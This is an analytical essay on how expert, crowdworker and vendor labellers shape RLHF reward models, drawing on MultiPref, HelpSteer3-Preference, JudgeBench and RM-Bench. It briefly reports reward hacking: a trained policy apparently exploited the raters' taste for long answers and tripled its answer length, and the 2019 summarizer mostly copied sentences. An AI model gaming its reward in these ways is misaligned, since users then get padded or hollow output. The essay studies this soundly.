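Uneven error rates can also reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers, even when every mistake is random. Suppose some pairs differ only in whether a dose is right, and pharmacists pick the right dose 90% of the time. Crowdworkers can barely tell which dose is right, so their error rate $e$ is 0.45 and they pick it 54% of the time. Other pairs differ only in clarity, and attentive raters prefer the clearer answer 70% of the time. Anyone can judge clarity, so $e$ is only 0.05 for these pairs and the observed rate is 68%. With clean labels, the right dose adds 2.20 to the reward and clarity adds 0.85, so a clumsy answer with the right dose beats a clear answer with the wrong one. With the crowdworkers'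 labels, the right dose adds 0.16 and clarity adds 0.75, so a reward model that sums these values will prefer the clear answer with the wrong dose. Buying more of the crowdworkers' labels makes both values more precise but doesn't correct the ranking.

Expert labels should help most on questions where lay raters are barely more accurate than chance. On questions where a crowdworker is right four times out of five, collecting more crowd labels could provide much of the same benefit.

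A systematic taste for length has a similar effect. Let $q$ be the score a rater would give an answer for its content, and suppose the rater adds a constant bonus $b$ to any long answer. Then

$$P(\text{short} \succ \text{long}) = \sigma\big(q_{\text{short}} - q_{\text{long}} - b\big),$$

and the short answer loses whenever the bonus exceeds its lead on content. Wu and Aji's overall ratings supply some real values. Among their crowdworkers, several major errors cost a long answer 66 Elo points, or 0.38 in Bradley-Terry units, while length was worth 121 points, or 0.70. The short correct answer therefore trails the long wrong one by 0.32, and a single label favors it 42% of the time. With 11 such labels it still wins the majority about 30% of the time. With 101 labels it wins roughly 5% of the time, and with 1,001 labels the chance is below one in a million. More labels make the reward model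 surer of the wrong order.

Wu and Aji's experts gave length a bonus of about 0.77, slightly more than the crowdworkers did, but reached the opposite verdict because they gave errors a penalty of 1.55. A developer who wants the short correct answer to win could therefore reduce raters' preference for length or find raters who notice errors. Experts apparently help only with the second.

The finished score doesn't separate the two influences, because a reward model compresses honesty, tone, length, taste and much else into one number, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains. Assuming a constant bonus for length is also a simplification. *Diverging Preferences* notes that raters favor long answers in aggregate but often disagree individually about how much detail they want.

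### MultiPref and the papers that train on it

Researchers could use MultiPref to measure how much of this happens in practice by training identical reward models, one on its expert labels and the other on its crowd labels. The dataset has 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Two experts with relevant graduate degrees and two crowdworkers labelled every pair, so each group supplied about 20,900 labels for the same answers.

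According to *Diverging Preferences*, the dataset's creators recruited both experts and crowdworkers through Prolific and asked about education to determine who counted as an expert. Using the same site removes one of the usual differences between the groups, but the contrast may be weaker than the one developers pay for. Someone on Prolific with a master's in biology is an expert by this criterion, but may be more like the crowdworkers than like a practicing cardiologist.

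In a fair test, the expert and crowd training sets should be the same size after ties are removed. Ties make up about 26% of the labels, and *ResponseRank* discards them, as is common. If experts call fewer ties than crowdworkers, they leave more usable pairs, and the number of pairs strongly affects the score. In *ResponseRank*, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 52.6 on RewardBench 2 after training on the full set and 46.2 after training on half of it.

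The test would also need many training runs. The score of 52.6 is an average over 30 runs with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of $2.7\sqrt{2}$, or 3.8. A researcher who trained one model per group could see a gap of seven points by chance. With 30 runs per group, the margin of error falls to about 1.4 points. Each run also used a new random split of the data and a new draw of labels, so a study that kept the split and labels fixed could probably get a somewhat smaller margin.

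*ResponseRank* did not run this test in its main experiments. Its researchers wanted to know whether a reward model learns more when it has information about the strength of each preference as well as its direction. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained it on a random mix of expert and crowdworker labels, and tested the results against the majority verdict of all four raters. Their method arranges a few pairs in order of strength and trains the model to give stronger preferences wider gaps. For two pairs with gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, where the first preference is the stronger, training maximizes

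$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The first factor rewards the model for making $s_1$ larger than $s_2$. The second factor, $\sigma(s_2)$, is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. With only one pair, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Measuring preference strength by agreement among the four raters raised the RewardBench 2 score from 52.6 to 55.6, and matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Using response time lowered the score to 47.2, about the same as assigning strengths at random. Faster choices often indicate stronger preferences, but these raters also had to justify their choices and mark several other dimensions, which probably affected response times more than preference strength did.

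The agreement measure counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts votes for the other answer, and divides the total by four. If both experts clearly prefer A and both crowdworkers clearly prefer B, agreement is zero, the same as if all four had called a tie. The method therefore gives the lowest strength to the pairs on which the two groups disagree most. That may be sensible for predicting a majority vote, but those are the pairs that would show what the experts add.

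*Diverging Preferences* found that on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, raters disagreed over which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.268. The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by hand, allowing more than one cause for each disagreement. In MultiPref, verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements, format to 20%, unclear prompts to 20% and errors in an answer to 14%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste.

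If that is right, expertise has little to contribute to many of MultiPref's pairs, since a graduate degree doesn't help someone decide how long an answer about necklaces should be. But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement afterward and agreed only moderately on them (kappa 0.59). If a crowdworker misses an error and picks the longer answer, the disagreement can look like one about length. Oversights seem to have caused many of the disagreements in the summarization project that Gooding and Mansoor cite, since agreement among its researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed their comparisons. Some of that rise could also have come from people deferring to their colleagues.

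The training results in *Diverging Preferences* fit the label-error derivation well. The paper trained one Bradley-Terry model on the majority label for each MultiPref pair and another on every individual label, including dissenting ones. On test pairs where no rater opposed the majority, the average predicted probability that a rater would choose the answer the model scored higher was 0.79 for the first model and 0.67 for the second. Flipping about 21% of the labels at random would produce the same drop. The same error rate predicts a drop from 0.66 to 0.59 on pairs that most raters called a tie, and the actual figure was 0.58. As the formula predicts, the gaps between answers' scores shrank but their order mostly stayed the same, and accuracy barely changed, from 66.3% with majority labels to 64.8% with all labels.

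Yet the researchers argue that most of those dissenting votes were sincere. Both can be true, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the share of votes. A fifth of raters with the opposite taste shrink the score gap exactly as much as a fifth of labels flipped by accident. Both models did slightly worse than chance at identifying the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. A reward model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer did better without losing accuracy, but it was also trained on both groups together.

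*Diverging Preferences* did not split the labels by rater group either, and its agreement figures pool all the raters. A split would be informative even without training a model. Four raters form six pairings: one of two experts, one of two crowdworkers and four mixed. Write $a$ for the rate of agreement within a pairing, leaving ties aside. If both groups share a standard and differ only in how often they slip, then

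$$2a_{\text{mixed}} - 1 = \sqrt{(2a_{\text{experts}}-1)(2a_{\text{crowd}}-1)}.$$

If experts agree with each other 80% of the time and crowdworkers 60%, random error alone would lead an expert and a crowdworker to agree about 67% of the time. Agreement well below that would indicate a systematic difference, and there are enough labels to detect a fairly small one. Uneven error rates would also move agreement away from 67%, so a shortfall wouldn't prove that the groups have different tastes, but it would show that more crowd labels can't simply replace expert ones.

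Other researchers have used MultiPref for related purposes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, trains on its overall labels, excluding ties. But a search for published comparisons of reward models trained separately on the expert and crowdworker labels found none. Such a comparison may be unpublished or hard to find, but its apparent absence is surprising because the labels are public and the models are small. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) notes that little is known about when and why one preference dataset is better than another, and proposes several ways to measure the difference, including how well a dataset tolerates noise.

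### A matched comparison on product reviews

*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues, 2024) uses the right design for this comparison, but on a different task. The task is to read an Amazon review and list what the customer used the product for. A review of an e-reader might yield "research" and "keeping in touch when away from home". Five sources labeled the same 2,000 reviews: the researchers themselves as experts, two vendors, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers then trained an identical copy of Flan-T5 Base, a small language model, on each set of labels and tested all five on another 2,000 reviews.

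The overall score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to reviews that mention a use and reviews that don't. The second column measures whether the model correctly detected that a review mentioned any use, and the third measures how closely the uses the model listed matched the reference.

| Source of training labels | Overall score | Noticed a use | Matched the use |
|---|---|---|---|
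| Experts | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Vendor A | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Vendor B | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The model trained on expert labels scored twice as high as the one trained on Vendor A's and more than three times as high as the one trained on Vendor B's. Since the reviews and the models were the same, the difference almost certainly came from the labels. Kohlenberg and colleagues also found a likely reason. Experts recorded a use in about 30% of the training reviews, Vendor A in 24% and Vendor B in 18%. The vendors' raters missed uses much more often than they invented them, and the models trained on their labels predicted fewer uses too. Because this difference is systematic, a larger order from the same vendor wouldn't have fixed it.

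Whether the experts won through expertise is less clear. They were authors of the paper who had spent a long time discussing the task and writing its guidelines. They had decided what counted as a use, including that "gift" did not, so they naturally applied the definition better than anyone else. They also labelled the test set, which favors any model that labels as they do. GPT-4 had some of the same advantage, since the researchers gave it labelled examples and chose its prompt by comparing its output with expert labels. In Coyne's terms this is extension, where a good rater reproduces the developer's verdict. For a developer, the result supports training raters carefully at least as much as hiring people with credentials.

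GPT-4's lead over the experts was not statistically significant. The model trained on GPT-4's labels was better at detecting that a review mentioned a use, while the model trained on the experts' labels was better at stating what the use was. When six experts labelled the same 100 reviews, their answers had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for repeated GPT-4 labels. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's consistency helped its model detect uses. The experts were better at describing uses that the reviewer had implied without naming, and their inconsistency evidently didn't cancel out that advantage.

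The raters wrote short phrases and the models learned to imitate them, so the study is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to reward modeling and doesn't measure preferences. A vendor's rater who skims a review can leave the answer blank, but one who skims a preference pair usually still has to choose, and will be right about half the time by luck. The threefold difference in scores therefore can't serve as an estimate for preference data. The procedure can still be used, but someone other than the experts should supply the test labels, or the test should use questions with answers that anyone can check.

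### Agreement is not the same as usefulness

Developers who can't compare rater groups sometimes keep only the pairs on which raters agree. If experts agree more than crowdworkers, as Chakrabarty's MFA readers did, the same reasoning would favor expert labels. Gooding and Mansoor tested the premise that pairs with high agreement make better training data, using summaries of Reddit posts. They drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from an existing collection of 64,832 human judgments. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the collection's mix of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four on 1,267 other comparisons.

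The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model, followed by the high-agreement set. The low-agreement set produced clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train a small summarizer. The mixed set again gave the best results, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, and the low-agreement set gave the worst. The high-agreement reward model did well on held-out comparisons but did not improve the summarizer on two of the three overlap measures.

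Their explanation is that raters agree most when one summary is obviously bad. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to reject ungrammatical summaries without learning to choose between two decent ones. Pairs that split the raters evenly train the model to give both summaries nearly the same score, so it learns little about what makes a summary good. This complicates the advice in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* to pair answers that differ more. Wider differences do give cleaner labels, but beyond some point the comparisons may be too easy to teach the model much.

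The mixed set was close in makeup to the random sample, as the researchers acknowledge, so its advantage is mostly evidence against filtering and doesn't show a much better way to collect data than the ordinary one. The mixed set also didn't do best on every measure. The researchers compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries on four qualities, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical order.

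| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | -0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance but was far behind the high-agreement set on factual consistency. The random sample had the highest average of the four. These figures have no margins of error, so the differences among the top three may be due to chance. If the gap on factual consistency is real, a developer who cares mostly about facts might reasonably want data with higher agreement than one who cares about coherence.

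The four sets differ in how much raters agreed, not in who the raters were, so they provide no direct evidence about experts. They do suggest where expert labels could be most useful. Among raters of similar ability, a pair with high agreement is usually easy, which limits how much a model can learn from it. Experts might agree on pairs that are hard for everyone else, such as two fluent answers of equal length that give different doses of a drug. Crowdworkers would split on that pair, and a filter for agreement would remove it. Pharmacists would presumably label it the same way nearly every time, which would give the reward model a reliable label on a difficult comparison. Such pairs are fairly easy to count if both groups have labelled the dataset. In MultiPref, they are the pairs on which the two experts agree and the two crowdworkers don't, though with only two raters per group, some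 of these will occur by chance.

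## Open preference datasets labelled by specialists

Commercial developers rarely publish their preference data, but public datasets have also moved from crowdworkers toward specialists. The clearest example is HelpSteer3-Preference, which Nvidia released in March 2025 with ablations, which train the same model on different parts of the data. These experiments allow some rough tests of what specialists add, but none is a matched comparison because each group of raters labelled different pairs.

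### From crowdworkers to managed raters

Crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, the English-language dataset that Anthropic released in April 2022. OpenAssistant, a multilingual dataset released a year later, relied on volunteers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider both low in quality because the prompts were simple, weak models wrote many of the answers, and checks on raters were limited.

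Chat-Hard, a part of the first RewardBench, tests whether a reward model can tell a good answer from a great one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF or OpenAssistant never got more than 60% of Chat-Hard right, where guessing gives 50%. The model got above 80% when it was trained on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data.

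That gap cannot be attributed to crowdworkers alone. Training on the original HelpSteer dataset, whose raters had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments, also produced scores at or below 60%. A smaller model scored no higher than about 55% whether it was trained on HH-RLHF or on the GPT-4-labelled UltraFeedback. GPT-4 also decided some of the "correct" answers in Chat-Hard, so the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

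HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers labelled, outperformed three other older datasets in one comparison. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models trained on 60,000 pairs from each of the four. On its benchmark, where guessing scores 50%, training on HH-RLHF led to an accuracy of 60.1%, compared with 56.9% for votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 54.1% for GPT-4's labels in a dataset called Nectar, and 52.2% for votes from visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. The prompts and answers also differed, so these results don't rank the raters, but crowdworkers' labels evidently had some value.

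Nvidia next tightened its control of the labeling. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the vendor Scale AI had three to five raters label each pair independently. They chose among six labels, from -3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, or declared both answers invalid. The researchers kept the three labels closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the pair if those three labels spanned more than two points. For example, they would drop a pair labeled -3, -1, 2 and 3, because the closest three labels, -1, 2 and 3, span four points.

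This rule removed 10% of the pairs. The researchers also excluded the 22% of the remaining pairs whose scores averaged out to zero, which left 7,118 pairs for training.

### Who labelled HelpSteer3-Preference

Nvidia added pools of specialist raters with HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. According to slides on the dataset, earlier public data mostly covered general chat because other subjects need experts, who are hard to recruit. The new dataset has four subsets, including one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

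| Subset | Pairs | Vendor | Extra requirement for raters | Source of prompts | How much longer the preferred answers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None | WildChat | 8.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | Scale AI | Degree in a relevant subject | WildChat | 10.6% |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | ShareGPT | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language | ShareGPT | 3.6% |

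WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. Seventeen models wrote the answers. Raters could search the web to check a claim but could not use a language model, and they had to justify each preference in a sentence or two. The procedure otherwise followed HelpSteer2-Preference, with three to five labels per pair and the same filter to keep the three closest labels, but a single "neither is valid" label now removed the whole pair.

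STEM and General come closest to a comparison of experts with ordinary raters, because they share a vendor, a source of prompts and a set of guidelines. But General did not require specific expertise, so a chemist could presumably have joined its pool too. The raters' locations also suggest that Scale AI drew on much the same workforce for both. The United States accounts for 57% of General and 59% of STEM, Britain for 17% of each, and Canada for 11% and 10%. In Code, by contrast, the United States accounts for 25%, India for 20% and Egypt for 15%.

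### Why the agreement figures say little

Wang and colleagues report nearly identical agreement for the two subsets, with a kappa of 0.896 for General and 0.894 for STEM. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering. The filtering makes it unsafe to conclude from these figures that the raters were excellent or that a degree made no difference to their consistency.

The measure is again a weighted kappa, here based on squared distances:

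$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average squared distance between two raters' labels for the same pair, and $D_e$ is the average squared distance if the labels came from unrelated pairs. Keeping only the three closest labels shrinks $D_o$ by design. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same raters' labels had a kappa of 0.489 before the filter, 0.843 after it, and 0.878 once pairs that averaged zero were also removed. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper reports only the filtered figure.

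How far can the filter carry bad data? Suppose five raters each pick one of the six labels at random. Every label is either positive or negative, so at least three of the five must fall on the same side, and three labels on the same side can't be more than two points apart. The filter therefore never removes a pair that has five labels. Working through the combinations, the three closest labels give a kappa of about 0.89, although the true agreement is zero. (If the step from -1 to 1 counts as one point instead of two, the figure is 0.82.)

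HelpSteer2-Preference kept 90% of its pairs, whereas random choices would survive the filter only 28% of the time with three labels per pair, so its raters were not guessing. Its raw kappa of 0.489 is also respectable for this kind of work. But good raters, mediocre raters and raters choosing at random could all produce a filtered kappa of 0.89, so we can't tell from the equal values for General and STEM whether the graduates agreed with each other more.

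The Multilingual subset's lower kappa, 0.857, is just as hard to interpret. Its raters used mild labels more often, which lowers $D_e$. Back-calculating from the published spread of preferences indicates that the retained labels were roughly as close together in this subset as in General.

Filtering also hides dissent that might matter. If three graduates prefer answer A by two points and two prefer B by the same margin, the dataset records unanimous support for A. The two who preferred B may have been careless, or they may have been the only ones who noticed an error.

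### Two benchmarks with checkable answers

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on two benchmarks whose correct answers mostly don't depend on raters' taste.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses difficult questions with known solutions, drawn from university-level exams, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, both written by the same model, so a reward model can't succeed by recognizing a stronger model's style. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The reward models that Tan and colleagues tested judged between 59.4% and 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

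RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can still pick the correct answer when the wrong one is longer or more heavily formatted. Its 1,327 prompts cover factual chat (129), safety (441), mathematics (529) and code (228). Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and other formatting. That gives nine pairings per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" pairings, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three "hard" ones.

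Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer that said the cat illustrates superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in its place. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, so the extra length affected the score much more than the error did.

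### Science graduates and general raters

Wang and colleagues trained all the reward models below from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives more weight to stronger preferences. Multiplying the JudgeBench percentages by the size of the benchmark gives whole numbers of correct answers.

| Training data | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | JudgeBench items right, of 350 | Coding items right, of 42 |
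|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 77.1 | 69.7 | 244 | 25 |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 68.9 | 241 | 28 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 72.0 | 252 | 23 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 69.4 | 243 | 25 |
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9 | 73.7 | 258 | 28 |
| All four subsets | 78.5 | 68.9 | 241 | 30 |
| All except STEM | 77.1 | 70.3 | 246 | 26 |
| All except General | 77.2 | 70.3 | 246 | 26 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 | 240 | 23 |

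The General model leads the STEM model on JudgeBench by three items. Even if the two models had differed on only those three items and General had won them all, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided, in favour of either model, one time in four. They surely differed on more items, which makes the lead even less meaningful. The STEM model's three-item lead in coding is no stronger as evidence.

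On RM-Bench, STEM leads by 1.3 points. The overall score averages the four subjects equally, so the 129 chat prompts count as much as the 529 in mathematics. If the nine pairings for a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, each overall score could have a standard error of up to about 1.4 points from sampling alone. Training adds more noise, as the repeated runs in *ResponseRank* showed for a smaller model on a different benchmark.

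Even if the STEM model's lead is real, it comes almost entirely from code, where the STEM model scored 68.5% and the General model 63.1%. In mathematics they scored 79.9% and 79.8%, and on JudgeBench's mathematics questions the STEM model got 42 right and the General model 46. This pattern would be odd if the raters' scientific training caused the lead. Raters in both pools had to skip any task that required writing or understanding non-trivial code, and one would expect a mathematics or physics degree to help first in mathematics.

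A better argument for the graduates is that they matched the General raters with about a quarter as many pairs. This could mean that the model learned more from each STEM label, or that a few thousand careful labels are enough for this model on these tests, whoever supplies them. The table gives some support to the second explanation. The model trained on all 40,476 pairs beat the STEM model by no more than a tenth of a point on either benchmark, and HelpSteer2-Preference, with no specialist pools and about 7,000 usable pairs, scored 77.3 and 68.6.

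Removing subsets gives a similar result. The full dataset scores 77.1 and 70.3 without STEM, and 77.2 and 70.3 without General, which is nearly four times as large. These differences are too small to show whether the annotators' degrees made the STEM labels especially valuable. If they did, removing those labels should lower the scores at least slightly more than removing the General labels. But STEM contributed as much to the RM-Bench score as the much larger General subset, which could be read in the graduates' favor.

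The choice of starting model, which is unrelated to the raters, had a far larger effect. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to write a critique before giving a score. With the same labels, such a model got 187 of the 350 JudgeBench items right when it started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and 263 when it started from a smaller model already trained to reason. The three-item difference between STEM and General is negligible compared with this difference of 76.

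The combined English model, trained on General, STEM and Code, got 258 items right, compared with 225 for Tan and colleagues' best reward model. About half of that gain appears without specialists, since the same starting model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference got 240. The raters could account for the remaining 18 items, but the newer dataset also has code prompts, longer conversations, answers from different models and more than four times as many pairs. The combined model was also the best of several mixtures on this benchmark, so its score is probably slightly inflated.

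### Why code labels didn't help with code

The model trained only on the Code subset, which software engineers labelled, got 65.5% on RM-Bench's code questions and 54.8% on JudgeBench's. The JudgeBench score is 23 items out of 42, and guessing would get 21. The STEM model, whose raters had skipped coding tasks, did better on both, even though code should be the simplest case for expertise because the engineers labelled the same kind of work that the benchmarks test.

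Wang and colleagues attribute this to their own instructions, which asked raters to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established coding style, as well as whether it worked. The benchmarks test only whether it works. Raters might well prefer a well-documented program with a bug to a correct contest solution with terse variable names and no comments. That preference is partly sensible for production software, because other people have to maintain the code.

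The other scores fit this account. The Code model had the highest accuracy of any model in the ablations on RM-Bench's easy pairings, at 94.0%, and one of the lowest on the hard ones, at 52.2%. It had learned to score elaborate answers higher. In the Code subset, the answers raters preferred were 19.4% longer than the ones they rejected, the widest gap of the four subsets, and comments make a program longer. These raters also mentioned length or detail in their reasons more often than raters in the other subsets.

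Difficulty probably played a part too, since even engineers find it hard to spot a subtle bug by reading code. Tan and colleagues saw something similar in language models. GPT-4o solved 74% of the JudgeBench coding problems when asked directly, but picked the correct program from a pair only 60% of the time. In mathematics, it was better at picking the correct answer than at solving the problem. If engineers have the same trouble with code, they will base many of their labels on whatever is easier to see, and the instructions had already directed them toward style.

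In Coyne's terms, this is extension. Engineers' work experience can't make their labels measure correctness if the guidelines also ask for neatness, so the poor score isn't evidence that engineers label code badly. A developer who hires them to judge correctness should ask about it on its own, and perhaps have them run the programs.

The same model did surprisingly well on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. It got 114 of 154 right, 16 more than the General model and more than any other Bradley-Terry model in the study. Nobody has convincingly explained why software engineers' labels on programs should help a model with law or chemistry questions, so the result calls for caution in attributing benchmark scores to the raters' profession.

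### Length, and what happened to the policies

The Multilingual model had the highest RM-Bench score, 82.4%, compared with 79.9% for the combined English model. RM-Bench is in English, and the Multilingual model's raters needed fluency in a language such as Chinese or Korean but no degree.

The Multilingual model was no better than the English model at finding errors. When both answers were short, it preferred the correct one 84.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the English model. When the wrong answer was long and the correct one short, the Multilingual model's accuracy fell to 78.3% and the English model's fell to 59.8%. On the easy pairings, where the correct answer was the longer one, the English model was more accurate, at 92.1% to 86.5%.

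These differences match the pattern in the labels. In the English subsets, preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones, compared with 4% in the Multilingual subset. Under the guidelines, raters were supposed to consider length only as a last resort and lean toward the shorter answer when two were tied, so the preference for longer answers apparently came from judgments of completeness or clarity.

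A lack of expertise doesn't explain the bias toward longer answers well. Wang and colleagues suggest that people without special knowledge may like beginner-friendly explanations, which run long, but the graduates and the engineers favored longer answers by a wider margin than the General raters did. The vendor may also have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from that of language, because Scale AI managed all three English subsets and Translated managed the fourth.

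Wang and colleagues next used three reward models to train policies, all starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The third was Nvidia's earlier reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 data. They trained the policies with REINFORCE Leave One Out, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the average of the others. They then tested the policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, with another language model judging the answers.

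| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | Hard pairings (%) | Policy's Arena Hard score | Mean answer length (characters) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 | 3,020 | – |
| English | 79.9 | 71.1 | 87.0 | 10,203 | 430 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.8 | 2,946 | 90 |
| Earlier HelpSteer2 model | 70.7 | 48.0 | 80.7 | 3,558 | 100 |

The Multilingual reward model was the least affected by response length, but it produced the weakest of the three trained policies. The English model produced the strongest, which led the Multilingual policy by 17 points. The older model's policy came second, even though that model did slightly worse than guessing on the hard pairings. The policies ranked in the same order on two other benchmarks.

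The English-trained policy's answers were more than three times as long as the starting policy's, and the average number of headings per answer rose from 0.6 to 9. The raters had preferred answers that were only 9% to 19% longer than the alternatives, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited this preference, producing answers much longer than those in the training data.

It is hard to say whether those answers are better, because language models that act as judges also tend to favor long, well-formatted answers, so the judge and the reward model may share a bias. Wang and colleagues argue that skipping unneeded material is easier for readers than asking a follow-up question. That argument is reasonable for a curious beginner, but weaker for someone who wanted a short answer and received 10,000 characters.

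One of the paper's own examples shows how a longer answer can introduce errors. When prompted for a folk tune in ABC notation, which represents music as plain text, the starting policy produced a tune and a short explanation. The English-trained policy added an introduction to the notation, a line-by-line commentary, a list of software and tips for composers. The commentary correctly gave the length of "A2" as a quarter note but gave "A4" as a whole note, although by the same rule it is a half note. One answer can't establish a pattern, but each extra section is another chance for error, and a judge that favours thorough answers may not check them.

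The experiment also varied more than the reward model. Each HelpSteer3 policy was trained on prompts from its reward model's dataset, so the Multilingual policy trained mostly in other languages before a test largely in English. It also trained for 90 steps, against 430 for the English policy. Either difference could account for part of the 17 points. Liu and colleagues, in their own work, used a version of Arena Hard that adjusts for length and formatting. Scores from that version would show how much of the English policy's lead comes from style.

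Liu and colleagues hoped RM-Bench would predict policy quality better than earlier benchmarks. In their data the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but it was based on only four reward models and narrowly missed statistical significance. Nvidia's three policies show the opposite relationship, so a developer who wanted a high Arena Hard score would have chosen badly by relying on RM-Bench. This doesn't refute the benchmark, because Liu and colleagues mostly measured mathematics, code and safety, where answers are right or wrong, while Nvidia measured what a judge preferred.

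The comparison with the older reward model provides the best evidence about specialists, but that evidence is weak. On WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real requests, the English-trained policy beat the HelpSteer2-trained one by 4.4 points on coding and by at most 1.4 in any other category, and it was slightly behind on planning and data analysis. HelpSteer2-Preference excluded code prompts, so the coding gain could come from having any code labels at all, and the engineers' expertise may have contributed little.

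### What the dataset leaves untested

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on how specialists compare with the obvious substitute, a language model playing the specialist. They argue that specialists' labels must be valuable because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still pay human specialists despite having the strongest models. These payments are some evidence that the companies believe the labels are valuable, but they don't show whether the companies have tested that belief, or whether they are buying better labels or merely labels on harder prompts.

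The guidelines also told raters to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which excluded the questions where expertise would matter most. As a result, neither physicians in the STEM pool nor untrained raters compared treatment plans. A careful person with a search engine could probably settle many of the remaining science questions, so a null result on them would be weak evidence about whether expert labels would improve a hospital's chatbot.

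There is weak evidence that the graduates judged differently. They used words related to correctness in 62.4% of their written reasons, compared with 49.4% for the General raters. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since facts matter more in a physics answer than in a story. They may be right, but testing this would require showing both groups the same prompts.

Comparing specialist and general raters directly wouldn't be especially hard. Scale AI could have General raters without science degrees relabel the 4,918 STEM pairs under the same guidelines, with three labels per pair, or about 15,000 in total. Nvidia already has the training code and the starting model. Publishing each group's agreement before filtering would show how often raters within it disagreed. However, the comparison would need a larger test set than JudgeBench. If two reward models disagree on a fifth of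 the items, a two-point difference between them becomes statistically significant only with about 1,900 items, more than five times as many as JudgeBench has.

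## What developers report about raters and vendors

Developers can compare vendors, rewrite instructions and see how the next model changes, so they know far more about their raters than outsiders do. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published accounts of how they found and checked the people who labelled their data. None contains a matched comparison, and they cover the raters' training and supervision much more than their credentials.

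### How OpenAI changed its labeling process

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters hired through Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The largest training runs used 60,000 of these choices. In a test on 1,024 texts of each kind, most raters preferred the model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

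The model had mostly learned to copy, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters slightly preferred the even cruder method of taking the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

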